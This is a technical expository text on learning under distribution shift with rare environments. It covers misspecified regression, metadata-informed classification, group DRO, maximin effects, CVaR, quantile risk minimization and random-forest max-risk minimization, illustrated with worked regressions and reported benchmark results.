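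*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that ERM can fail on a rare environment even when the family contains a nearly correct predictor. The paper's construction uses a family of two predictors. Suppose that one is off by 0.05 on every input, so its squared error is 0.0025 everywhere. The other is exact on 99 percent of inputs and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 1 percent, so its average squared error is slightly less than 0.0025. ERM with infinite data picks the second. In an environment made up of that 1 percent, its squared error is almost 0.25, about a hundred times the first predictor's error there.

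In general, the error due to misspecification can grow by a factor of the largest ratio of the new input density to the training density. Amortila and colleagues also show that it can't grow by more than a constant times that ratio.

A method called disagreement-based regression avoids the problem. It compares each candidate with every other, but only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a set threshold, and picks the candidate that does best in its least favourable comparison. In the example, the two predictors differ by only 0.05 on 99 percent of inputs. A threshold of 0.15 excludes those inputs, and the first predictor does better on the rest. The method needs no data from the new environment, but the basic version needs a threshold at least three times the error of the nearly correct predictor.

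### Giving the predictor the environment

In the regression where the coefficient of $X_2$ is 1 in common environments and $-4$ in rare ones, the conflict disappears if the predictor can see the kind of environment and use a separate coefficient for each. With $a = 1$, the average excess risk becomes

$$(1-p)(1-b_c)^2 + p(-4-b_r)^2 ,$$

where $b_c$ and $b_r$ are the coefficients for common and rare environments. The minimum is zero, at $b_c = 1$ and $b_r = -4$, for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

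The model must be able to use the information, though. If a linear model receives the environment as one more input, it can shift all its predictions up or down in the rare environments, but its coefficient for $X_2$ stays at $1-5p$. To let that coefficient vary by environment, we can add the product of the environment indicator and $X_2$ as an input, or use a network that can learn such a product.

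Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, work out how much this kind of information is worth for classification. Let $D$ be the environment and $M$ the metadata, meaning whatever the predictor learns about the environment besides the input $X$. The metadata might be the age of the person who labelled a sentence, or a sample of unlabelled texts by the same writer. Once $D$ is known, $M$ adds nothing about the input or the label. The lowest attainable error rates with no, partial and full information about the environment are

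$$R^*_{\text{pool}} = E\big[1-\max_k P(Y=k \mid X)\big],$$
$$R^*_{\text{DI}} = E\big[1-\max_k P(Y=k \mid X, M)\big],$$
$$R^*_{\text{full}} = E\big[1-\max_k P(Y=k \mid X, D)\big].$$

Domain-informed (DI) ERM is ordinary ERM over predictors that take both $x$ and $m$ as inputs. The optimal risks always satisfy $R^*_{\text{pool}} \ge R^*_{\text{DI}} \ge R^*_{\text{full}}$, because a classifier can ignore extra information.

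The main theorem bounds the difference between the first two risks. Let $f_{\text{pool}}$ and $f_{\text{DI}}$ be the optimal classifiers without and with metadata. Let the margin $\gamma(x,m)$ be the probability of the most likely label, given $x$ and $m$, minus that of the second most likely. Then

$$E\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf 1\{f_{\text{pool}} \ne f_{\text{DI}}\}\big] \;\le\; R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{DI}} \;\le\; P\big(f_{\text{pool}} \ne f_{\text{DI}}\big).$$

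For a given $x$ and $m$, metadata makes no difference if the two classifiers agree. If they disagree, the informed classifier picks the most likely label and the pooled one picks a label that is at best the second most likely, so the informed classifier's chance of being right is higher by at least the margin and at most 1. Metadata therefore helps most when the classifiers disagree often and the informed one is confident.

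With only two possible labels, the lower bound is exact. When the third environment makes up 1 percent of the pooled coloured digits and the metadata is the environment itself, the classifiers disagree on every digit in that environment and nowhere else. The average margin on those digits is 0.8, so using the metadata lowers the average error by 0.8 percentage points, while the error in the third environment falls from 90 to 10 percent.

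Zhu and colleagues derive a simpler guarantee for problems with strong posterior drift. If the margin is never below $\gamma$, and two independent draws of metadata for the same input lead to different best labels with probability at least $\epsilon$, then metadata lowers the optimal error rate by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. This guarantee can be loose. For the digits, $\gamma$ is 1/7 and $\epsilon$ is about 0.02, so the guaranteed reduction is only about 0.14 percentage points, while the actual reduction is 0.8.

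Ignoring the environment does not hurt performance when the same classifier is optimal with no, partial and full information about the environment. Zhu and colleagues call this a universal Bayes classifier. One exists, for example, when each input can occur in only one environment.

Even then, metadata can help a restricted family of classifiers. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, inputs in the common environment lie between 0 and 2 and have a positive label above 1, while inputs in the rare environment lie between 4 and 6 and have a positive label above 5. A classifier with a single threshold does best with the threshold at 1, but it then labels every rare input positive and gets half of them wrong. A linear classifier that also takes the environment as an input can use a different threshold in each environment and make no errors. They prove that this kind of benefit vanishes as the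 family becomes flexible enough to do without metadata.

### Partial information and rare environments

Metadata often only partly reveals the environment. The same argument bounds the remaining gap, $R^*_{\text{DI}} - R^*_{\text{full}}$, by how often and how confidently the fully informed classifier disagrees with the partly informed one.

Rarity makes partial information less useful. If the regression with rare environments at 1 percent also has a warning flag that appears in 90 percent of rare cases and 5 percent of common ones, only 15 percent of flagged cases are rare. With $q$ as the probability that a case is rare given the flag, the best coefficient of $X_2$ is $1-5q$, which is 0.23 for flagged cases and still far from $-4$. The average excess risk in the rare environments falls only from 24.5 to 18.6. Minimizing average risk requires discounting weak evidence for a rare environment,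 so the predictions change much only when the evidence is strong.

### Annotators, reviewers and image styles

Zhu and colleagues compared domain-informed ERM with what they call pooling-ERM on three tasks. Unlike pooled ERM, pooling-ERM gives every environment equal weight, but both ignore the environment when making predictions.

| Task and measure | Model | Without metadata | With metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
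| Sentiment labels by annotator, accuracy | BERT | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Amazon star ratings, accuracy | nomic-embed | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Amazon star ratings, 10th-percentile reviewer | nomic-embed | 55.1% | 56.4% |
| Image styles, accuracy | CLIP, small | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Image styles, accuracy | CLIP, large | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Image styles, accuracy | DINOv3, small | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Image styles, accuracy | DINOv3, medium | 91.3% | 94.0% |
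| Image styles, accuracy | DINOv3, large | 95.4% | 96.2% |

In the first task, people rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale, and each annotator was an environment. Annotators often disagreed. Of the five who rated "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life", two found it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. The metadata was a profile with twelve fields, including age, income, region and politics. Like pooling, Group DRO ignores the environment when it makes predictions, and it scored no better, at 49.1 percent.

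The jump to 90.5 percent doesn't show that profiles help with new people, because the training and test sets have the same annotators, according to *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The counts are consistent with this, since Zhu's training set contains 1,481 annotators, the same number that *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists for the whole dataset. A twelve-field profile may well identify one person among that many, so the model could be learning individual habits.

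Orlikowski and colleagues tested this possibility by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, a language model, on five annotation datasets, including this one, using age, gender, race and education as the profile. Profiles improved predictions mainly for annotators with a unique combination of attributes, with no consistent gain for people who shared a common profile. The gain was negligible for annotators absent from training. Deng and colleagues gave each annotator a learned numerical representation instead of a profile. Accuracy on new annotators fell from 43.9 percent with the text alone to between 37.0 and 40.8 percent with these representations.

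For rare environments that do appear in training, recognizing the individual is a legitimate solution. Each annotator supplied about 41 labels, or 0.07 percent of the data, and the average accuracy could not reach 90 percent unless the model predicted most annotators' labels well. Drift can't be the whole explanation. A profile contains no more information than the annotator's identity, yet Deng and colleagues' method, which uses identity, reached only 64.6 percent with BERT. The rest of the difference must come from how the models were built and trained.

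Zhu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on frozen text and profile features, and the results fit the point about products in the regression. With one set of features, adding the profile raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 43.1 to 43.9 percent and a small neural network's from 53.9 to 83.4 percent. A linear classifier can only add a score for the profile to a score for the text, whereas the network can use the profile to change how it scores the text.

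The Amazon task is a better test of new environments, because none of the 1,334 test reviewers appeared in training. The metadata was 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. It raised average accuracy by 1.2 points, while the reported uncertainty for the method without metadata was 1.1 points over three runs. This experiment suggests that writing style is at most a weak predictor of how generously a person awards stars.

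The image task has little or no posterior drift, since a drawing of a dog and a photograph of a dog have the same label. Zhu and colleagues trained the models on three of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth, with a short description of the style as metadata. They expected any gain to be smaller for larger models, and for CLIP it was. For DINOv3, the medium model gained more than the small one, so size alone does not explain the pattern.

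### When a model can infer the environment

A large model may not need metadata if it can infer the environment from the input. In *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) give the example of MRI scans from different brands of machine. The edge of an image might reveal the brand while the centre shows the disease. If the input always identifies the environment, the different environments' rules never apply to the same input, so they don't conflict. Then $P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X, D)$, and a sufficiently flexible model family contains one predictor that is best in every environment.

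This answers the objection from posterior drift only if the model also learns to recognize the rare environment and apply the right rule there. If training stops slightly short of the minimum, the model can miss a very rare brand entirely.

Several inputs from the same environment may give a predictor enough information about that environment when one input does not. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict each label from the current input and the unlabelled inputs that came before it. They prove that with no earlier inputs, the optimal network makes the same predictions as the pooled predictor. As the sequence grows, the optimal network's loss approaches that of the best predictor for the environment, provided that the inputs eventually reveal everything about the environment that matters for the label.

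Müller and colleagues state two necessary conditions for such context to help. The label must depend on the environment even when the input is known, which rules out covariate shift. The context must also reveal something about the environment that the input does not. The two-type regression meets the first condition but not the second. Its inputs have the same distribution in every environment, so no number of unlabelled cases would identify the environment. A few labelled cases usually would, because coefficients of 1 and $-4$ produce very different labels unless the noise is large.

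Müller and colleagues test the conditions by training models with and without the extra context and comparing their accuracy. They warn that this comparison can mislead in both directions. A model that is too simple or has too little data may fail to use helpful context. Context can also appear to help when there is no drift, for example when a linear model has to fit a curved relationship. A gain from context therefore does not prove that the environments need different predictors, since a larger model might predict well in all of them without it.

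## Objectives that give rare environments more weight

When environments conflict and the predictor cannot tell them apart, the training objective determines which get worse predictions. Average risk weights each environment by its share of the data, and other objectives weight them differently. We can compare these objectives on the two-type regression, where the label is $X_1 + \eta X_2$ plus noise, with $\eta = 1$ in common environments and $\eta = -4$ in rare ones. The rare environments now have 5 percent of the weight. All the objectives below set the coefficient of $X_1$ to 1, so they differ only in the coefficient $b$ of $X_2$.

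Minimizing average risk with a share $q$ of rare environments gives $b = 1-5q$. If another objective gives a value $b$, minimizing average risk would give the same value with a share $q = (1-b)/5$ of rare environments. The table calls this share the implied weight.

| What training optimizes | $b$ | Implied weight of rare environments | Excess risk, common | Excess risk, rare | Average excess risk |
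|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th-percentile risk | 1 | 0% | 0 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Average risk | 0.75 | 5% | 0.06 | 22.6 | 1.19 |
| Smallest explained variance | 0 | 20% | 1 | 16 | 1.75 |
| Mean risk of the worst 20 percent | −0.25 | 25% | 1.56 | 14.1 | 2.19 |
| Largest excess risk | −1.5 | 50% | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

These figures assume equal noise in all environments and unlimited data.

### Minimizing the largest risk

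The most direct alternative is to choose the predictor with the lowest maximum risk over the training environments. That maximum also bounds the predictor's risk on every mixture of those environments, because the risk on a mixture with shares $q(e)$ is the average $\sum_e q(e)R_e(f)$, which cannot exceed the largest $R_e(f)$. With $b = -1.5$, the average excess risk is 6.25 however common the rare environments become, whereas with the pooled coefficient it can range from 0.06 to 22.6.

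In this example, the predictor does worse than always predicting zero in the common environments, which make up 95 percent of the data. Its excess risk there is 6.25, compared with 2 for always predicting zero.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm for training neural networks this way, known as group DRO. It requires the group of every training example. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

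1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and update the group's weight by $q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{s_q \ell}$, where $s_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model's parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - s_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$, an ordinary gradient step multiplied by the group's weight.

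A group with persistently high losses gains weight exponentially, so the model's updates soon concentrate on it. As its loss falls below that of other groups, its weight falls too. An earlier algorithm instead at each step picked the group with the worst average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

In the regression, suppose for simplicity that each round uses the exact risks and refits the model completely, with $s_q = 0.1$. The rare environments start with a weight of 5 percent and an excess risk 22.5 higher than that of the common ones. In the first round, their weight relative to the common ones therefore grows by a factor of $e^{2.25}$, or about 9.5, which raises it to 33 percent of the total. Their weight is 54 percent after the second round and 49 percent after the third, and it converges to 50 percent, where the two risks are equal.

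For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on the algorithm's expected error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups, so doubling the number of groups more than quadruples the steps needed for the same bound. In their experiments, a pass over the data took less than 5 percent longer than in ordinary training.

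Fixing the weights from the start, for example at the 50 percent where they end, does not always minimize the worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues show that suitable fixed weights exist when the losses and the model family are convex, but finding them requires solving the worst-case problem first. Without convexity, they may not exist. Suppose three models have losses of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0.6 and 0.6 in two environments. The third has the lowest worst-case loss, but for any fixed weights, one of the other two has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, so weighted training never selects the third.

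Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. In Waterbirds, a network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the network classifies hair colour, and blond men make up under 1 percent of the photographs. In MultiNLI, a language model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" are a misleading cue for contradiction. Each cell in the table below gives the average accuracy followed by the worst-group accuracy.

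| Task | ERM | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early because reweighting has little effect on a network that already fits all its training data. Equal weighting produced most of the improvement in the two image tasks but failed in MultiNLI, where the network fitted the smallest group extremely well and fitted the others less well as a result. Group DRO avoids this because it reduces a group's weight once that group's loss is low.

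Average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points, a much milder drop in performance than in the regression. But in these tasks, as in the cows and camels example, one predictor can work for every group, and the networks only had to stop relying on a misleading cue. The results are good evidence that group DRO can remove a dependence on a spurious feature with little loss of average accuracy. They provide little evidence about how much average performance would drop when environments need different predictors.

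### Risk and regret can disagree

Largest risk and largest excess risk lead to the same predictor only if the noise is equal everywhere. Suppose that the noise has variance 30 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones. The risks are then

$$R_c = 30 + (1-b)^2, \qquad R_r = 1 + (4+b)^2 .$$

The common risk is at least 30 for any $b$. At $b=1$ it is exactly 30 and the rare risk is 26, so the largest risk is 30, and any other coefficient gives a higher maximum. Minimizing the largest risk is meant to protect the worst-off environments, but here it gives the same predictor as ignoring the rare environments completely. Minimizing average risk gives a coefficient of 0.75 and a slightly lower rare risk.

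More generally, let $D$ be the noise variance in the common environments minus that in the rare ones. For $D$ between −25 and 25, the largest risk is lowest when the two risks are equal, which happens at

$$b = \frac{D-15}{10} .$$

When the rare and common environments are equally noisy, the coefficient is −1.5. At $D = -25$, the rare environments are the noisier ones and the coefficient is −4, so 5 percent of the data determines the predictor for all environments.

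Regret removes this dependence by subtracting the lowest attainable risk in each environment, here 30 and 1. The regrets are $(1-b)^2$ and $(4+b)^2$, and the larger of the two is lowest at $b=-1.5$ whatever the noise. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* proves that noise does not affect the solution for any model family that contains every environment's best predictor. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that minimizing the largest regret guarantees uniformly small regret under suitable conditions, and that minimizing worst-case risk does not guarantee this.

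Regret is harder to compute than risk because it requires an estimate of the lowest attainable risk in each environment. This usually means fitting a separate model for each one, and a rare environment may not have enough data to fit a good model. Waterbirds and the other tasks above avoid this problem because every group has a single label. A predictor that always answers "waterbird" makes no errors on waterbirds on land, so the lowest attainable error for that group is zero and regret equals risk.

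Minimizing regret is not always fairer, either. People in the noisy common environments already have the worst predictions, and moving from $b=1$ to $b=-1.5$ raises their risk from 30 to 36.25. Anyone who judges a predictor by the error people experience could reasonably prefer $b=1$. Regret suits the view that a predictor should be judged only on errors that a better predictor would have avoided.

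### Maximin effects

The maximin predictor of Meinshausen and Bühlmann maximizes the smallest explained variance, the improvement on always predicting zero. For linear models it has a simple geometric description. Let $\beta$ be the predictor's coefficients, $c$ the true coefficients in an environment, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of second moments of the inputs, which is the same everywhere. The explained variance is

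$$V(\beta, c) = 2\beta^\top \Sigma c - \beta^\top \Sigma \beta .$$

They prove that the maximin coefficients are the point $\gamma$ with the smallest $\gamma^\top\Sigma\gamma$ in the convex hull of the environments' coefficients, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. When $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, this is the point of the hull nearest the origin.

To see why, suppose there are finitely many types of environment. For a fixed $\beta$, the explained variance is linear in $c$, so its minimum over the environments equals its minimum over their convex hull. We can then use the minimax theorem to swap the maximization over $\beta$ and the minimization over $c$. For a fixed $c$, the best $\beta$ is $c$, which gives an explained variance of $c^\top\Sigma c$. We then minimize this quantity over the hull.

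In the regression, the two types of environment have coefficients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-4)$. Their convex hull is the line segment between these points, and the point on it closest to the origin is $(1,0)$. The predictor with these coefficients uses $X_1$ alone, as in the original illustration, and explains a variance of 1 in every environment. The pooled predictor explains 1.94 in the common environments and −5.56 in the rare ones.

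By the theorem, the maximin predictor depends only on which environments exist, not on their weights, so it is $(1,0)$ whether the rare environments have 5 percent of the weight or one millionth. Extreme environments also have limited influence, because enlarging the hull can only leave the point nearest the origin where it is or bring it closer. If the rare coefficient changes from −4 to −400, the maximin predictor stays at $(1,0)$, whereas minimizing the largest excess risk moves $b$ to −199.5 and produces an excess risk of about 40,000 in every environment.

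When the conflict is mild, with a rare coefficient of 0.5, the nearest point is instead $(1, 0.5)$, the coefficients of the rare environments. The common environments then have an excess risk of 0.25 and the rare ones have none. The maximin predictor favours the environments with the weakest effects, since they have the least variance to explain.

The choice of zero as the baseline matters because, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out, a baseline inside the hull, such as the pooled coefficients, would make the problem trivial. Moving the pooled coefficient of 0.75 towards −4 hurts the common environments, and moving it towards 1 hurts the rare ones, so keeping the pooled predictor gives the best guarantee relative to that baseline.

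### The mean of the worst environments

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance also called the superquantile, is the mean risk over the worst share $\kappa$ of environments. It lies between the average risk and the largest risk.

With $\kappa = 20$ percent, the tail in the regression contains all the rare environments, which make up 5 percent of the total, and enough common environments to fill the other 15 percent. The rare ones are therefore a quarter of the tail, and the best coefficient is $1 - 5\times 0.25 = -0.25$. In both kinds of environment, this predictor does better than one that always predicts zero. A tail of 100 percent gives the coefficient that minimizes average risk, and any tail of 10 percent or less gives −1.5.

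CVaR also limits the average risk when the mix of environments changes, because it equals the highest average risk over all mixes in which no environment's share grows by more than a factor of $1/\kappa$. For $\kappa=20$ percent, the factor is 5, so the rare environments could grow from 5 to 25 percent of cases. With $b=-0.25$, the average excess risk is at most 4.69 under any such change, compared with 5.69 for the pooled predictor.

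*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (2022) puts such objectives into one form:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in Q} \sum_{i=1}^m q_i R_i(\theta),$$

where $Q$ is a convex set of allowed weights that includes equal weights. If $Q$ contains all possible weights, this is group DRO. A smaller $Q$ makes the objective less pessimistic. Given 20 environments of equal size, for instance, limiting each weight to one quarter yields the mean risk of the worst four.

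### Quantiles

A quantile objective asks for a low risk in most environments instead of all of them. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that training and test environments are independent draws from one meta-distribution. They then minimize the smallest $t$ for which

$$P_e\big(R_e(f) \le t\big) \ge \alpha .$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the objective is the worst-case risk, ignoring environments with probability zero. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it is the 90th-percentile risk $t$, so a new environment has a risk of at most $t$ with probability at least 90 percent.

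In the regression, this objective leads to higher risk in the rare environments than minimizing average risk does. The common environments make up 95 percent of the total, so a predictor can meet the 90 percent requirement however high its risk is in the rare ones. The best choice is $b=1$, which has a 90th-percentile excess risk of 0 but an excess risk of 25 in the rare environments. For any $\alpha$ above 0.95, the requirement has to include rare environments, and the best coefficient jumps to −1.5.

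CVaR does not have this gap because it averages over the whole tail instead of using only the value where the tail begins. A user who wants the quantile objective to protect environments of weight $p$ has to set $\alpha$ above $1-p$, which requires knowing roughly how rare those environments are.

The practical algorithm, empirical quantile risk minimization (EQRM), responds to rare environments more gradually than the exact quantile does. Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to the observed risks and minimize its quantile, because a few training environments provide little information about the upper tail. In the simplest version, the distribution is normal and the 90th percentile is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. Minimizing this value with the true mean and standard deviation in the regression gives $b=-0.65$, because the rare environments increase the standard deviation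 even though they lie beyond the 90th percentile.

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the spread of risks dominates and the algorithm looks for a predictor with equal risk in every environment. This is a poor target if the noise variance differs between environments. With variances of 30 and 1, the risks are equal only at $b=1.4$, where both are 30.16. At $b=1$ they are 30 and 26, so both are lower. Eastwood and colleagues use equal risk to recover causal relationships, and they state that this requires the causal predictor to have the same risk in every environment.

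Their main test used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which each camera is an environment. They trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others.

| Method | Mean risk | 90th-percentile risk | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

EQRM lowered risk in the tail, but it also lowered the mean risk, which ERM is supposed to minimize. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras may not come from the same distribution as the training cameras. In either case, weighting the tail more heavily would not fully explain the gain. Group DRO's highest risk on the new cameras was greater than ERM's, so a method that targets the worst training environment won't necessarily do well in the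 worst new one.

In a second test, on molecules, ERM had a lower mean risk than EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ (0.051 against 0.053), but its largest risk was more than twice as high (16.04 against 7.16). The theory predicts this trade-off, but the environments contained 3.6 molecules on average, so the largest risk may come from a few unusual molecules.

### Maximum risk minimization with random forests

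Most work on worst-case training uses linear models or neural networks. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* extends worst-case training to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each. The paper's recommended method, MaxRM, grows the trees as usual, then recomputes the constants to minimize the largest risk over the training environments. Recomputing them is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it.

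The method works with squared error, regret or negative explained variance. For all three, the paper proves that the largest value over all mixtures of the training environments equals the largest value over the individual environments. This is less obvious for regret, because the best predictor changes with the mixture. The lowest attainable risk on a mixture is a minimum of functions that are linear in each environment's share of the mixture, so it is concave. Regret is the predictor's risk, which is linear in the shares, minus this concave function, so it is convex and reaches its maximum at a single environment.

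Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, and the model family contains all averages of the training environments' true regression functions. Then the guarantee for regret and explained variance extends to any environment whose true regression function is one of those averages. In the two-type regression, $b=-1.5$ keeps the regret at or below 6.25 for every $\eta$ between −4 and 1, including values that never occurred in training. The guarantee for squared error may not extend this way when the noise varies between environments.

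In a simulation with three equally large environments, an ordinary forest had a largest squared error of 24.9 and a pooled error of 12.8. The modified forest lowered the largest error to 16.8, close to the theoretical minimum of 16.6, but raised the pooled error to 13.7. Recomputing all the constants after every split gave almost the same result but took nearly 40 times as long.

The paper also used house prices from the 25 largest counties in a California census dataset. It divided the counties into five groups of five and tested on each group in turn after training on the other 20 counties. MaxRM had a lower largest error than the ordinary forest in four of the five tests, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In the remaining test, its largest error was 0.653, compared with 0.525 for the ordinary forest. With 200 random choices of test counties, MaxRM did better in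 126, or 63 percent, so its advantage was real but far from reliable. The theorem covers new counties only if they resemble mixtures of the old ones.

Group DRO with a neural network did worse than the ordinary forest in all five tests. The reason is probably the type of model rather than the objective, because the network also did worst in a simulation with identical environments, where minimizing the largest risk and minimizing the average risk should lead to the same predictor. MaxRM matched the ordinary forest in that simulation.

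### How many environments a min-max learner needs

A min-max learner can protect only against environments like those it has seen. Dwork and colleagues ask how many randomly sampled environments it needs for its classifier to have error at most $\tau$ in all but a fraction $\gamma$ of environments. They assume that some classifier in the family has error slightly below $\tau$ in every environment, but they make no assumption about how the environments resemble each other.

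For a finite family of $N$ classifiers, a simple calculation gives the idea. Suppose that a classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ in more than a share $\gamma$ of environments. The chance that $n$ sampled environments include none of its failures is at most $(1-\gamma)^n$, so the chance that any such classifier escapes detection is at most $N(1-\gamma)^n$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

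$$n \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\gamma} .$$

With 1,000 classifiers and $\gamma=\delta=0.05$, that is about 200 environments, assuming enough data in each to measure the error rates accurately.

For infinite families, Dwork and colleagues measure flexibility with the domain shattering dimension $d$. For a given margin $\Delta$, the family shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some classifier in the family has an error below $\tau-\Delta$ in every environment in the first part and above $\tau$ in every environment in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter.

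In their earlier example, one classifier has an error of 0.3 everywhere and the other has an error of 0 or 0.5, depending on the environment. With $\tau=0.4$ and $\Delta=0.05$, the first passes and the second fails in any environment where the second's error is 0.5, so the pair shatters a set containing one such environment. Shattering two environments would take four classifiers, so $d=1$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of environments where the min-max classifier fails is at most of the order of

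$$\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n} .$$

Dwork and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in general, although their lower bound uses a slightly larger set of environments and a slightly stricter error threshold. They also show that $d$ is at most a constant times $h\log(1/\Delta)$, where $h$ is the VC dimension. Any family that can be learned from finitely many examples in one environment can therefore be learned from finitely many environments.

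The guarantee does not cover types of environment whose total weight is below $\gamma$. If rare environments have 5 percent of the weight, a random sample of 20 environments contains none of them 36 percent of the time. If the sample contains none, a min-max learner would set $b=1$ in the regression and leave the rare environments with an excess risk of 25.

### The objection that worst-case training is too pessimistic

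Eastwood and colleagues argue that worst-case predictors tend to be too conservative because the worst case is unlikely to occur. The regression supports their argument, since $b=-1.5$ multiplies excess risk in the common environments by 100 to benefit 5 percent of the cases.

Bad data make the problem worse. Suppose one clinic with 5 percent of the records coded its outcomes with the wrong sign, so that its coefficients appear to be $(-1,-1)$ while all the others have $(1,1)$. Minimizing the largest excess risk and maximin both give $(0,0)$, which discards the information in the other 95 percent of records. Minimizing average risk gives $(0.9, 0.9)$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard a maximin predictor of zero as a warning that an ordinary regression may mislead, which is useful if someone then finds the coding error. They also allow the maximin predictor to ignore a small share of the most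 extreme environments, but this could also exclude genuine rare environments.

The usual way to make these objectives less pessimistic is to choose the set of possible test distributions more carefully. In much of the older theory, this set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, including many that could never arise. Sagawa and colleagues consider such sets too pessimistic and restrict theirs to mixtures of known groups.

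Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse the same choice for sets defined by a radius $r$ around the training data. Their bound on the excess loss after a shift has one term that falls as $r$ grows, because the set comes closer to the new distribution, and another that rises, because training becomes more cautious. A larger radius is therefore not always safer, and choosing a good one requires some knowledge of how large the shift will be.

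The same is true of the mix of environments. The CVaR coefficient of −0.25 has a lower average risk than the pooled coefficient only if the rare environments' share in use exceeds 15 percent, and the coefficient of −1.5 only if that share exceeds 27.5 percent. If every environment must meet a minimum standard, however, the relevant question is whether any single predictor can meet it in all of them, regardless of how probable the worst case is.

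## When rare environments supply too little data

A predictor can fail in a rare environment because the training data contains too few examples from it, even when the environments do not conflict. About $np$ of the $n$ training examples come from an environment with weight $p$. At $p = 0.01$, a dataset of 1,000 examples contains about 10 from the rare environment.

The regression with a coefficient of 1 in common environments and −4 in rare ones has no conflict if the predictor can see the kind of environment and use separate coefficients. But it then has to learn the rare coefficients from the rare examples alone. When least squares fits $d$ coefficients to $m$ examples, with independent standard normal inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess risk is

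$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{m-d-1},$$

which is close to $\sigma^2 d/m$ when $m$ is much larger than $d$. In the rare environment $m = np$, so the excess risk there scales with $1/(np)$. With 1,000 examples, $p = 0.01$ and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.002 in the common environments and 0.29 in the rare ones. With eight inputs instead of two, the figures are 0.008 and 8.

This failure is also hard to see in the average risk. A rare environment with weight $p$ has excess risk of about $\sigma^2 d/(np)$, so it contributes about $p \cdot \sigma^2 d/(np) = \sigma^2 d/n$ to the average, which does not depend on $p$. A rare environment therefore adds about as much to the average as a common one, however large its own error.

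More data fixes this failure but does not resolve a conflict between environments. With two inputs, ten times as many examples in the same proportions would cut the excess risk on the rare environment from 0.29 to 0.02. For a pooled predictor without access to the environment label, that risk would stay at about 24.5. Pooling helps if the environments share some coefficients, because examples from common environments then help estimate them.

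The classical bound for classification follows a similar pattern. For a linear rule on ten inputs, it allows a gap between training and test error of 3.5 percentage points with 100,000 examples, but 27 points for an environment with only 1 percent of those examples.

The problem is harder when nobody knows which examples belong to the rare environment. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha_0$ of the inputs. They estimate a fixed model's largest loss over all of them from $n$ inputs with $m$ labels each. If losses never exceed $M$, the estimation error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

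$$\frac{M}{\alpha_0}\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}{\min(m,n)}} .$$

Because $\alpha_0$ is outside the square root, halving the smallest share requires four times as many labeled examples for the same guarantee. If the environment were known, twice as many would be enough. Noise makes unknown groups even harder to find. In a toy dataset from Duchi and colleagues, 85 percent of the examples have noisy labels, and a method that concentrates on the highest losses mostly selects examples from this noisy majority instead of the other 15 percent.

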